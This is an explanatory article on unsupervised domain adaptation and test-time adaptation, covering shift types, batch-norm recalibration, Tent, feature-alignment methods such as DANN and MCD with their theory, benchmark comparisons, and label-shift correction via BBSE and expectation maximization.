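# Test-time adaptation and unsupervised domain adaptation

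## A trained model meets new data without labels

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one dataset that have to work on another. In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), the second dataset has no labels (correct answers), and the developer uses it to adjust the model before deployment. In test-time adaptation (TTA), the model keeps changing while it is in use, guided only by the inputs it receives. Both approaches exist because unlabeled data from a new setting is usually cheap, while labels for it are expensive or come too late.

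Fog can greatly increase an image classifier's error rate. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50 is a 50-layer neural network commonly used as a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that ResNet-50 picks the wrong category for 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs. They also made copies of those photographs with five levels of artificial fog. At the thickest level, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured an error of 75.6%. The objects and the network were the same, but fog lowers contrast and washes out texture, so the network's later layers receive activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) outside the range on which they trained.

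A model can be trained further on labeled foggy photographs, but getting enough of them is slow. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded Swiss street scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, and professional annotators marked what each pixel showed. Each image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,000 hours for all 4,006. Fog also hid things from the annotators, so they used a clear-weather photograph of the same place to finish each image. A car that drives into fog can't wait for these labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that a deployed model has to keep predicting before anyone can collect and annotate the new data.

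A diagnostic model can do worse at a new hospital if part of its accuracy came from recognizing the hospitals it was trained on. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from an outside system in Indiana. Ranking patients only by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital, without using the X-ray, already gave an AUC of 0.861 on the first test. Much of the network's score could therefore have come from recognizing which hospital an image came from, which would not help at a third hospital. In two of the study's five comparisons, however, the outside result did not differ significantly from the inside one.

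### What can change between the two domains

A domain, in the definition of Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. The source domain, pₛ(x, y), is the distribution that supplied the labeled training data. The target domain, pₜ(x, y), is the one on which the model must work, and from it the developer has only inputs x. Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

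p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) presents these shifts in this notation.

- Covariate shift: pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), while pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x). Gray, low-contrast pictures become common, but a picture of a bus is still a picture of a bus.
- Label shift: pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y), while pₛ(x | y) = pₜ(x | y). The new hospital sees more pneumonia, and pneumonia looks the same on the film.
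- Concept shift: pₛ(y | x) ≠ pₜ(y | x), while pₛ(x) = pₜ(x). Radiologists at the new hospital apply a stricter criterion before they write "pneumonia" under an identical image.

Label shift changes the correct class probabilities for an individual image even though the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Where 10% of patients have pneumonia, seeing the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. Where 30% have it, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, or about 79%. Concept shift is harder to handle without labels, because the distribution of inputs is the same in both domains and the shift can't be detected from unlabeled data.

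Real data can shift in several ways at once. Another hospital may have different scanners as well as different patients. According to Xiao and Snoek, most test-time methods assume covariate shift, although some newer ones handle label shift or both.

### What data is at hand, and when

Methods also differ in which data they assume the developer can still access. A company may distribute a model without its training data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and even where the data is available, reprocessing a million source images during use may take too much computation. The settings in the table follow from these constraints.

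| Setting | Available for adapting | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labeled source data and unlabeled target data | Before deployment |
| Source-free adaptation | Trained model and the whole unlabeled target set | Before the final predictions, often in many passes |
| Test-time adaptation on one batch | Trained model and one or a few inputs | Just before answering; the model then returns to its original state |
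| Online test-time adaptation | Trained model and a stream of inputs, each seen once | During use; changes carry over to later inputs |
| Continual test-time adaptation | Trained model and a long stream whose distribution keeps changing | During use, with no reset |

Liang and colleagues count source-free adaptation as a kind of test-time adaptation, whereas Xiao and Snoek, like the table, use "test-time adaptation" only for changes made alongside prediction. In the related method of test-time training (TTT), the model takes a few training steps before predicting, on a task whose labels come from the input itself, such as estimating how far an image has been rotated. In its original form, TTT requires access to the source training, because the model must learn the rotation task there too.

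### Entropy, gradient steps and batch normalization

A classifier's last layer produces one score zᵢ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With three classes and natural logarithms, a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.11, while a hesitant one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an entropy of about 1.09, close to the maximum of log 3, or 1.10. Entropy can be computed without labels. Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct and entropy rose as the corruption got heavier, so it gives some information about errors on unlabeled data.

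A gradient step is the basic move of training. It needs a loss L, a number that is lower when the network does better, and it shifts the network's parameters θ a short way in the direction that reduces L:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Ordinary training computes the loss by comparing predictions with labels, but adaptation has to use a substitute. Entropy is a popular one, and another is the pseudo-label, which is the model's own answer treated as correct. Neither substitute is safe on its own. Gradient steps can push the entropy of a single prediction to zero by giving all the probability to whichever class is ahead, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore minimize the entropy of a whole batch, a group of inputs that the network processes together, over parameters that all the inputs share.

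Batches matter for a second reason, which is batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced this kind of layer to speed up training, and it became standard in image networks. For each feature, the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations in the current batch, rescales every activation, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns like its other parameters:

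x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. After training, the layer switches from the batch's own statistics to stored means and variances from the training data. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend only on that image, not on the others in its batch.

In fog the stored values are wrong. Say that a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and that fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1. The next layer expects activations centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and gets a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from the corrupted images. Averaged over all types and grades of corruption,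 ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when the statistics came from all 50,000 images with the same corruption. Eight images at a time were enough for 48.6%. A few images give only a rough estimate of a mean, so for small batches they blended old and new:

μ = (N μₛ + n μₜ) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of target images, and N is the weight on the stored mean, as if that mean came from N training images. The same weighting applies to the variance.

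For the thickest fog, Niu and colleagues report that recomputing the statistics cut the error from 75.6% to 51.5% without any gradient steps. Tent, Wang and colleagues' method, also recomputes the statistics, then takes one gradient step on the entropy of each batch, changing only the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of a network's parameters. This reduced the error to 42.5%. When Niu and colleagues reset the model after every batch, the error was 53.2%, slightly worse than with recomputed statistics alone. Tent's extra gain in fog thus came from updates accumulated over the stream, which is the practical difference between the one-batch and online rows of the table.

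The same update can also increase error. Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. On this hard shift, the network misclassified 71.3% of the images without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent. Two UDA methods, which trained jointly on the labeled source data and the unlabeled target data, reduced the error to 45.5% and 38.7%.

### The standard benchmarks

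Five test sets come up again and again.

- ImageNet-C applies 15 computer-generated corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities. Its summary score, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages over the corruption types.
- CIFAR-10-C does the same to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.
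- Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs.
- VisDA asks a model that has learned from computer renderings of objects to recognize the same 12 classes in real photographs.
- WILDS collects datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals or wildlife cameras in different places.

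Scores on corruption benchmarks are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues report an error of 40.8% for an unadapted 26-layer network on CIFAR-10-C, while Niu and colleagues report 28.4%, largely because the first figure covers only the highest severity and the second averages over all five. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for models that stay fixed, and they asked researchers not to train on its images. An adaptive method learns from those images, though without labels, so its score measures something different from a frozen model's. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting scores both with and without adaptation.

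Results on artificial shifts may also overstate how well the methods work. Sakaridis and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had tested most UDA methods for street scenes only on the shift from computer-generated images to real ones taken in good weather. On ACDC's real images of fog, night, rain and snow, a network trained on clear daytime scenes scored 38.0 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true regions. Adapting it with any of four well-known methods of the time (AdaptSegNet, ADVENT, BDL and CRST) lowered the score to between 32.7 and 37.7. Another method, FDA, raised it to 45.7.

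### What to change

Researchers disagree about which part of the model the unlabeled data should correct. One long-standing approach trains the network until its features, the internal representation it builds of its input, look alike for source and target data, so that a classifier that works for one should work for the other. Where only the mix of classes has changed, there is a case for leaving the features alone and correcting the output probabilities for the new class proportions. Tent adjusts a small set of the network's parameters during use and keeps the rest as trained, while self-training updates the whole model using its own pseudo-labels.

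The remaining view is that the weights should stay fixed and effort should go into better training beforehand. Schneider and colleagues found some evidence for this. Recomputing the statistics of a large network trained only on ImageNet lowered its mean corruption error by 9.9 points. The gain was 0.1 points for the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and a still larger network with that pretraining got 1.6 points worse.

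Much of the dispute is about whether unlabeled data is enough to identify the right correction. The same change in the inputs may call for new features under one kind of shift and new class proportions under another, and a wrong guess can leave the model worse than before. The published gains can also be hard to achieve in practice, because every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and a developer without target labels cannot check which values work. A model that updates during use may collapse over a long stream of inputs, becoming less accurate than if it had never been adapted, and someone who controls part of the stream may be able to steer it. The same questions apply to language models that learn at test time, whose answers are not limited to a fixed list of classes. Hospitals and car makers also face a question of approval, since the model in use is no longer quite the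 one that passed the tests.

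## The case for matching the features of the two domains

Suppose that foggy and clear photographs produced features with the same distribution, and that the same features always went with the same label. The network's last layer, which classifies those features, would then make errors at the same rate in fog as in clear weather. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), Ganin and Lempitsky aimed to train networks whose features have matching distributions in the source and target domains, so that under covariate shift their accuracy should be the same in both.

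A developer can check whether the features of the two domains match, without target labels, by training a second classifier to predict which domain an input came from. If this classifier does no better than chance, the features carry no information about the domain that this kind of classifier can use. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) built a training method around this check in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* and justified it with a theorem about the target error.

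### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for problems with two classes. They start from a set H of possible classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Any classifier h in H has an error εₛ(h) on the source domain and an error εₜ(h) on the target domain, and

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

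The first term, the source error, can be measured on the labeled data. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves. The argument assumes that λ is small, meaning that one classifier can do well on both domains. For a spam filter trained on many people's mail and then used for a new user, λ is small if users mostly agree on what spam is. Measuring λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a source classifier.

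The middle term measures how far apart the domains are, from unlabeled data alone:

d(S, T) = 2 max |Prₛ(h ≠ h′) − Prₜ(h ≠ h′)|

The maximum runs over all pairs of classifiers h and h′ in H. If some pair disagrees on 2% of source inputs and 12% of target inputs, and no pair has a bigger gap, then d is 0.2. A classifier with a source error of 5% and a λ of 0.04 would then have a target error of at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04, or 19%.

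The proof uses disagreement between classifiers to bound the target error of h. On the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target domain exceeds the rate on the source domain by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

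A more general distance, such as the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to any set of inputs, would also yield a bound. But that distance can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that couldn't cause errors for any classifier in H.

The version of the bound for real samples has one more term, which allows for the error in estimating d from m unlabeled inputs per domain:

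4 √((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabeled reviews for each type of product. They used linear classifiers over 1,600 word and phrase counts, so D was 1,601. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left this term out and compared only the shapes of the theoretical curves and the measured error curves, which matched. The theorem is therefore a guide to what a method should reduce, but it gives no usable guarantee for a particular model.

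### Estimating the distance from a domain classifier's error

No one can search through every pair of classifiers either, so researchers use a cheaper estimate called the proxy distance, which comes from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and two colleagues. A developer mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs, labels each one with its domain, trains a classifier on part of the mixture, and measures its error ε on the rest. The proxy distance is

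2(1 − 2ε)

An error of 0.5, which is pure guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 2(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2.

The estimate tends to be too low because training may miss the best domain classifier, and even the best one gives a smaller value than the theorem's comparison of pairs of classifiers. A large proxy distance is therefore good evidence that the domains differ, but a small one is weaker evidence that they match.

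The 2006 paper also shows why a small distance isn't enough. Its task was to label each word with its part of speech, using 100 tagged sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* as the source domain and biomedical abstracts as the target. The paper compared three sets of features. The first was the original set, about three million yes-or-no features of a word and its context. The second compressed these at random to 200 numbers. The third used structural correspondence learning, which picks out features common in both domains and describes the others by how often they occur with the common ones.

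| Features | Training loss on source text | Proxy distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Random compression made the domains hard to tell apart, but it destroyed information about nouns and verbs, and the target error more than doubled. Structural correspondence learning kept that information and had the lowest error. It improved only modestly on the original features, even though it reduced the distance between the domains from near its maximum to about a ninth of that.

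### Five ways to make the features match

Most methods in this family minimize a sum of the form

(classification loss on source data) + w × (distance between source and target features)

These methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the two domains' features. The weight w sets how much source accuracy training can give up for a closer match. Recomputing the batch normalization statistics, which helped so much in fog, already matches the features in part, since it gives each feature the same mean and variance in both domains.

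**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares averages of smooth functions of the features. If some smooth function has a different average in the two domains, the distributions differ. A kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity between two points, makes it possible to check a very large set of such functions at once:

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 mean k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are source features, and t and t′ are target features. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in the source domain and is always 0 in the target domain. The two means are equal, but with the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2) the three averages are 0.57, 1 and 0.61, so MMD² is about 0.35. Long and colleagues used this distance in deep networks in 2015 and combined several kernels to make the estimate more robust, according to *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yoo and colleagues, 2022).

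**Covariance matching**, the idea behind Deep CORAL (2016), compares how features vary together in the two domains. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, up to a constant factor. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both domains, with a correlation of 0.8 in the source and none in the target. Batch normalization would not correct this difference, because the means and variances already match, but the covariance loss is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 before the constant factor. The loss takes little computation, but it does not detect differences that leave the covariances unchanged, such as a shift in the mean.

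**Domain-adversarial training** replaces the fixed formula with the domain classifier itself. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues has three parts: a feature extractor F, a label predictor C that works on the features, and a domain classifier D that estimates the probability that the features came from the target domain. The objective is

min over F, C; max over D: L₁(F, C) − w L₂(F, D)

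L₁(F, C) = −meanₛ log C(F(x))ᵧ

L₂(F, D) = −meanₛ log(1 − D(F(x))) − meanₜ log D(F(x))

L₁ is the usual classification loss on source data, where C(F(x))ᵧ is the predicted probability of the correct label. L₂ is the domain classifier's loss on both domains. Maximizing over D makes L₂ small, which trains D to tell the domains apart, while minimizing over F makes L₂ large, so the features of the two domains become harder to distinguish. When D can do no better than output ½ for every input, L₂ is 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

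Ordinary training software only minimizes. Ganin and Lempitsky got around this with a gradient reversal layer between F and D. On the forward pass the layer leaves the features as they are, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −1. D then takes a normal step that lowers L₂, while F takes a step that raises it:

F ← F − η(∂L₁/∂F − w ∂L₂/∂F)

If the two derivatives for one parameter of F are 0.1 and 0.3, and w = 1, the bracket is −0.2, so the parameter goes up by 0.2η. This makes the domains harder to separate but slightly increases the classification loss on source data. The weight w controls this trade-off.

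In a small demonstration, Ganin and colleagues drew source points from two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and made a target domain by rotating new points from the same crescents by 35 degrees and removing their labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points correctly but misclassified some of the target points. The same network with adversarial training classified both sets correctly. The link with the theorem requires a domain classifier at least as flexible as the label predictor, because a weaker one may miss a difference between the domains that still causes errors.

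**Class-conditional alignment** matches the domains class by class, which none of the three methods so far does. Features usually form a cluster for each class, but *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) notes the objection that a single domain classifier ignores these clusters and matches the two domains as wholes. Foggy buses could be matched with clear trucks, and foggy trucks with clear buses, and the overall distributions would still agree. The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) therefore multiplies the features by each predicted class probability before giving them to the domain classifier. For example, features of (2, 1) with class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) become (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1), so the domain classifier compares likely buses mainly with likely buses. *DART* (2018) uses the same product, with true labels for the source data and predicted labels for the target data.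 Both methods rely on the model's own predictions for the target labels, and wrong predictions pull images toward the wrong class during training.

**Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD)** does without a domain classifier and uses two label predictors on top of the same features. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the features and both predictors on the labeled source data.
2. Hold the features fixed and change the predictors so that they disagree as much as possible on target inputs while staying accurate on source inputs.
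3. Hold the predictors fixed and change the features so that the disagreement on target inputs shrinks.

This procedure follows the theorem closely. Both predictors are accurate on source data, so they rarely disagree there, and Prₛ(h ≠ h′) is close to zero. d(S, T) therefore depends almost entirely on their disagreement on the target domain, which step 2 maximizes and step 3 reduces. *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (2023) describes MCD as approximating the divergence by the discrepancy between two classifiers. Step 3 also moves target features away from the boundary between classes, because two accurate predictors can most easily disagree there.

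Other methods use optimal transport, which measures the smallest total distance the source features would have to move to match the target features. As Liu and colleagues explain, this distance shrinks as two distributions approach each other, even before they overlap. The divergence behind conventional adversarial training stays constant until they overlap, so it provides no gradient for bringing them closer.

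### The reported gains and newer networks

When Ganin and colleagues introduced DANN, they reported that a small version beat the best earlier method on the Amazon reviews, and that a deep version improved considerably on the best earlier accuracy on Office, an older benchmark of photographs of office objects. These comparisons date from 2015 and cover only the methods and networks of that time.

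Gains in later papers are hard to compare because the papers start from different baselines. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the published code of several methods, switched off the adaptation, and trained on source data only. The accuracy should have been the same each time, but it varied significantly. CDAN's code, for instance, evaluates ten crops of each test image, and another method's code uses a deeper classifier. Kalluri et al. then rebuilt the methods in a common framework and changed the backbone, the pretrained network each method is applied to.

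One test used DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 categories and six styles, to see how well models trained on real photographs could recognize clip art. A ResNet-50 without adaptation got 44.9% of the clip art right, and the best adaptation method raised that by about 9 points, a relative gain of 20%. Swin, a vision transformer of similar size, got 55.5% without adaptation, and the best method added only about 4 points, a relative gain of 7%. Even without adaptation, Swin beat the best published result for an adapted ResNet-50, 54.5%. The pattern was the same in Office-Home when models trained on art images were tested on product photographs, where the best gain fell from 18% with ResNet-50 to 8% with Swin.

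Better networks thus reduce much of the gain from alignment, much as Schneider and colleagues had found for recomputed statistics. But alignment still helped in this test, and CDAN, a method from 2018, outperformed more recent methods on Swin and two other newer backbones. Kalluri and colleagues kept each method's original settings, however, and most earlier work had compared methods on ResNet-50, so careful tuning for the new backbones might recover some of the lost gain. The backbones were also small by current standards, with 22 to 30 million parameters and pretraining on the standard ImageNet set. Kalluri and colleagues left vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, to future work.

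The gains depend even more on the kind of shift. The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on one million ImageNet images, with and without four UDA methods newer than DANN.

| Method | Photographs to clip art | Bird photographs to drawings | Places in the USA to places in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.5% | 50.2% | 34.6% |
| MDD | 42.4% | 59.8% | 30.8% |
| DALN | 47.6% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
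| ToAlign | 49.3% | 62.8% | 30.4% |
| MemSAC | 50.8% | 62.9% | 33.0% |

All four methods helped when the style of the image changed but did harm when the model had to recognize kinds of places on another continent. Kalluri and colleagues don't explain the harm, which persisted when they pretrained the network on photographs of places. Some kinds of place may be more common in one region than in the other, in which case forcing the overall feature distributions to agree would match places of different kinds.

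Changing the pretraining data often improved accuracy as much as adapting did. On the bird drawings, pretraining on a million nature photographs instead of ImageNet raised accuracy without adaptation from 50.2% to 58.8%, and adapting with MemSAC then raised it to 67.3%.

More unlabeled data helped surprisingly little. With a quarter of the target images, most methods came within one point of the accuracy they reached with all of them, and the domain classifier's accuracy also leveled off at around a quarter. Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict with Ben-David and colleagues' theory, in which more target data should lower the error. The conflict is weaker than they suggest, because more data shrinks only the sampling term of the theory's upper bound on the error.

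### Whether invariance produces the gains

The theorem treats the features as fixed, but alignment changes them, and this can make λ larger. A network can make two domains indistinguishable by discarding information it needed to predict the labels, as the random compression did for parts of speech. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best joint classifier had a much higher error on DANN's features than on those of an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. So d may fall while λ rises, and without target labels a developer can observe only d. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that reducing the divergence may not suffice when no classifier does well on both domains. The later discussion of what unlabeled data can identify covers proofs that alignment can fail outright.

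Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) raised a different challenge in *Connect, Not Collapse* by getting good target accuracy from features that differ plainly between domains. They first used contrastive pre-training on unlabeled images from both domains. This method makes two altered copies of each image by cropping and recoloring it, and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and unrelated images different ones. They then trained the network further on labeled source images only. The resulting model matched or beat strong UDA methods, including ones based on DANN, on DomainNet and three other benchmarks.

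They then trained classifiers to tell apart two DomainNet styles within the same class, and two classes within the same style. A lower error means that the features keep the two groups further apart.

| Features | Error at telling domains apart | Error at telling classes apart |
|---|---|---|
| DANN with strong image alterations | 13.6% | 5.7% |
| SwAV (contrastive pre-training) | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| CLIP (pretrained on images with captions) | 4.6% | 1.4% |

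In the contrastive features, two domains are about as easy to separate as two classes. The proxy distance for SwAV would be about 1.7, near its maximum of 2, yet the classifier carries over from one domain to the other. DANN's features bring the domains closer together, but a newly trained classifier still identifies the domain about 86% of the time. DANN's gains therefore can't come from complete invariance either, at least on this benchmark.

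Shen and colleagues explain the result with an example of four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photograph and a butterfly photograph. Only the sketches have labels. Tight cropping may make a clock and a butterfly look alike, and removing color may make a photograph look like a sketch. Let α be the chance that such alterations connect two images of the same class in different domains, β the chance for different classes in the same domain, and γ the chance when both class and domain differ. The explanation requires α and β to both be larger than γ, which is plausible because turning a clock photograph into a butterfly sketch means changing both class and domain.

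Under that condition, contrastive training with a limited number of features keeps one direction that separates clocks from butterflies and another that separates sketches from photographs, and drops the direction that mixes the two. With class first and domain second, the four images have these positions:

- clock sketch (1, 1)
- butterfly sketch (−1, 1)
- clock photograph (1, −1)
- butterfly photograph (−1, −1)

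A linear classifier trained on the two sketches can use only the first coordinate, since the second is the same for both. That coordinate also classifies the photographs correctly, so the target error is zero. But the domains are perfectly separable, so d(S, T) for linear classifiers reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound on the target error is at least 1 and therefore uninformative. Matching the features is one way to make the bound small, but a classifier can transfer perfectly without it.

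Shen and colleagues also tested this account on twelve pairs of domains in DomainNet, where the ratios between the estimated connection strengths explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy. When they pretrained on subsets of images chosen to make the connections unfavorable, accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. The formal proof assumes a simplified random model of the connections, so it doesn't cover every real dataset, and the method still needs unlabeled target images before deployment. The account also leaves open why alignment works where it does. Both approaches may succeed because they place images of the same class, such as clocks, near each other, and the overall distance between sketches and photographs may matter little.

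## The case for correcting only the class proportions

Matching the features of two domains can do harm when the classes occur in different proportions. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia at the source hospital and 40% at the target hospital. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, a classifier that flags 10% of the source patients also flags 10% of the target patients. It therefore misses at least 30 of the 40 pneumonia cases in every 100 target patients.

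Under label shift, only the class proportions change, so the network can keep its features, but its probabilities still reflect the old proportions. A developer can estimate the new proportions from unlabeled data and rescale the network's outputs to match, without changing its weights. If the shift really is label shift, the estimate approaches the true proportions as the data grows. The bound behind feature matching gives no comparable guarantee, because its term λ stays unknown.

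### Estimating the new proportions

Take a classifier that flags 80% of patients with pneumonia (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 90% of patients without it (a specificity of 0.9). At the source hospital, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 17%. At the target hospital it flags 38%. Some of these are false alarms and some sick patients go unflagged, so 38% isn't the prevalence. If p is the prevalence, then

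0.38 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

and p = 0.28/0.7 = 0.4.

This calculation uses the source hospital's sensitivity and specificity at the target hospital. Label shift justifies this because the classifier is a fixed function of the X-ray. If the X-rays of sick patients have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier flags the same share of them at both.

Epidemiologists had a forerunner of this estimator for screening tests in 1966. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for modern classifiers with any number of classes and called it black-box shift estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of source inputs that the classifier labels i and that really belong to class j. This is the confusion matrix, which a developer can measure on held-out source data. Let μᵢ be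 the share of target inputs that the classifier labels i, and let wⱼ = pₜ(y = j) / pₛ(y = j) be the factor by which class j has become more or less common. Then

μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ

For the hospital, the two rows of the system are

0.08w₁ + 0.09w₀ = 0.38

0.02w₁ + 0.81w₀ = 0.62

and the solution is w₁ = 4 for pneumonia and w₀ = 0.667 for no pneumonia. These are 0.4/0.1 and 0.6/0.9.

The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but its confusion matrix must have an inverse. If it flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate, the share of flagged patients would carry no information about prevalence. Every class in the target domain must also occur in the source data. When these conditions and the label shift assumption hold, Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values. They also bounded the error for n held-out source examples, m target examples and k classes.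 With high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here c is a constant and σ measures how well the classifier separates the classes. The bound grows with 1/σ², so it is larger for a weak classifier, which has a small σ. In the hospital example, with 1,000 target patients, the flagged share of 38% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the prevalence estimate. For a classifier that flagged 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 16 points.

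Small samples can give impossible answers. If the classifier flagged 5 of 100 target patients, the equation would give a prevalence of −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty for weights far from 1, so the estimate departs from "no change" only as far as the data support. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) computes a probability distribution over the possible class proportions instead of a single estimate. This distribution excludes negative proportions and stays wide for any two classes the classifier doesn't separate.

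The predicted labels can also show whether a correction is necessary. Under the same conditions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of predicted labels have changed. Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits after removing half of the fives from one sample. A test on the classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a leading test on the images. They recommend correcting only after such a test finds a shift, since correcting for a shift that hasn't happened may damage the classifier.

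### Correcting the predictions

Bayes' rule turns the weights into new probabilities. Under label shift, pₜ(x | y) equals pₛ(x | y), which is proportional to pₛ(y | x) / pₛ(y). Multiplying by the new proportion pₜ(y) and making the results add up to one gives

pₜ(y | x) = w_y pₛ(y | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ pₛ(j | x)

Suppose the network gives a target patient a 0.3 probability of pneumonia. The corrected probability is (4 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.3 + 0.667 × 0.7), or about 0.72.

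Lipton and colleagues instead used the weights to retrain the classifier on the source data, multiplying each example's loss by w. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that such weighting has worked less well than expected in deep networks. Rescaling the outputs takes almost no computation, and a developer can repeat it whenever the proportions change. However, it requires well-calibrated probabilities, whereas BBSE can estimate the proportions from a poorly calibrated classifier.

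### Expectation maximization

If the probabilities are trustworthy, they can also supply the estimate of the new proportions. Alexandari and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind that Saerens and co-authors published in 2002:

1. Start with the source proportions as the guess for the target.
2. Use the current guess to rescale the prediction for every target input with the formula above.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities over all target inputs. The averages are the next guess.
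4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the hospital example, a flagged patient at the source has a 47% chance of pneumonia (0.08/0.17) and an unflagged one a 2.4% chance (0.02/0.83). With 38% of target patients flagged, the first estimate of prevalence is 0.38 × 0.47 + 0.62 × 0.024, or 19%. This is too low because the probabilities are still based on a prevalence of 10%. The next estimates are 28%, 34% and 37%, and they converge to 40%, the same answer as before.

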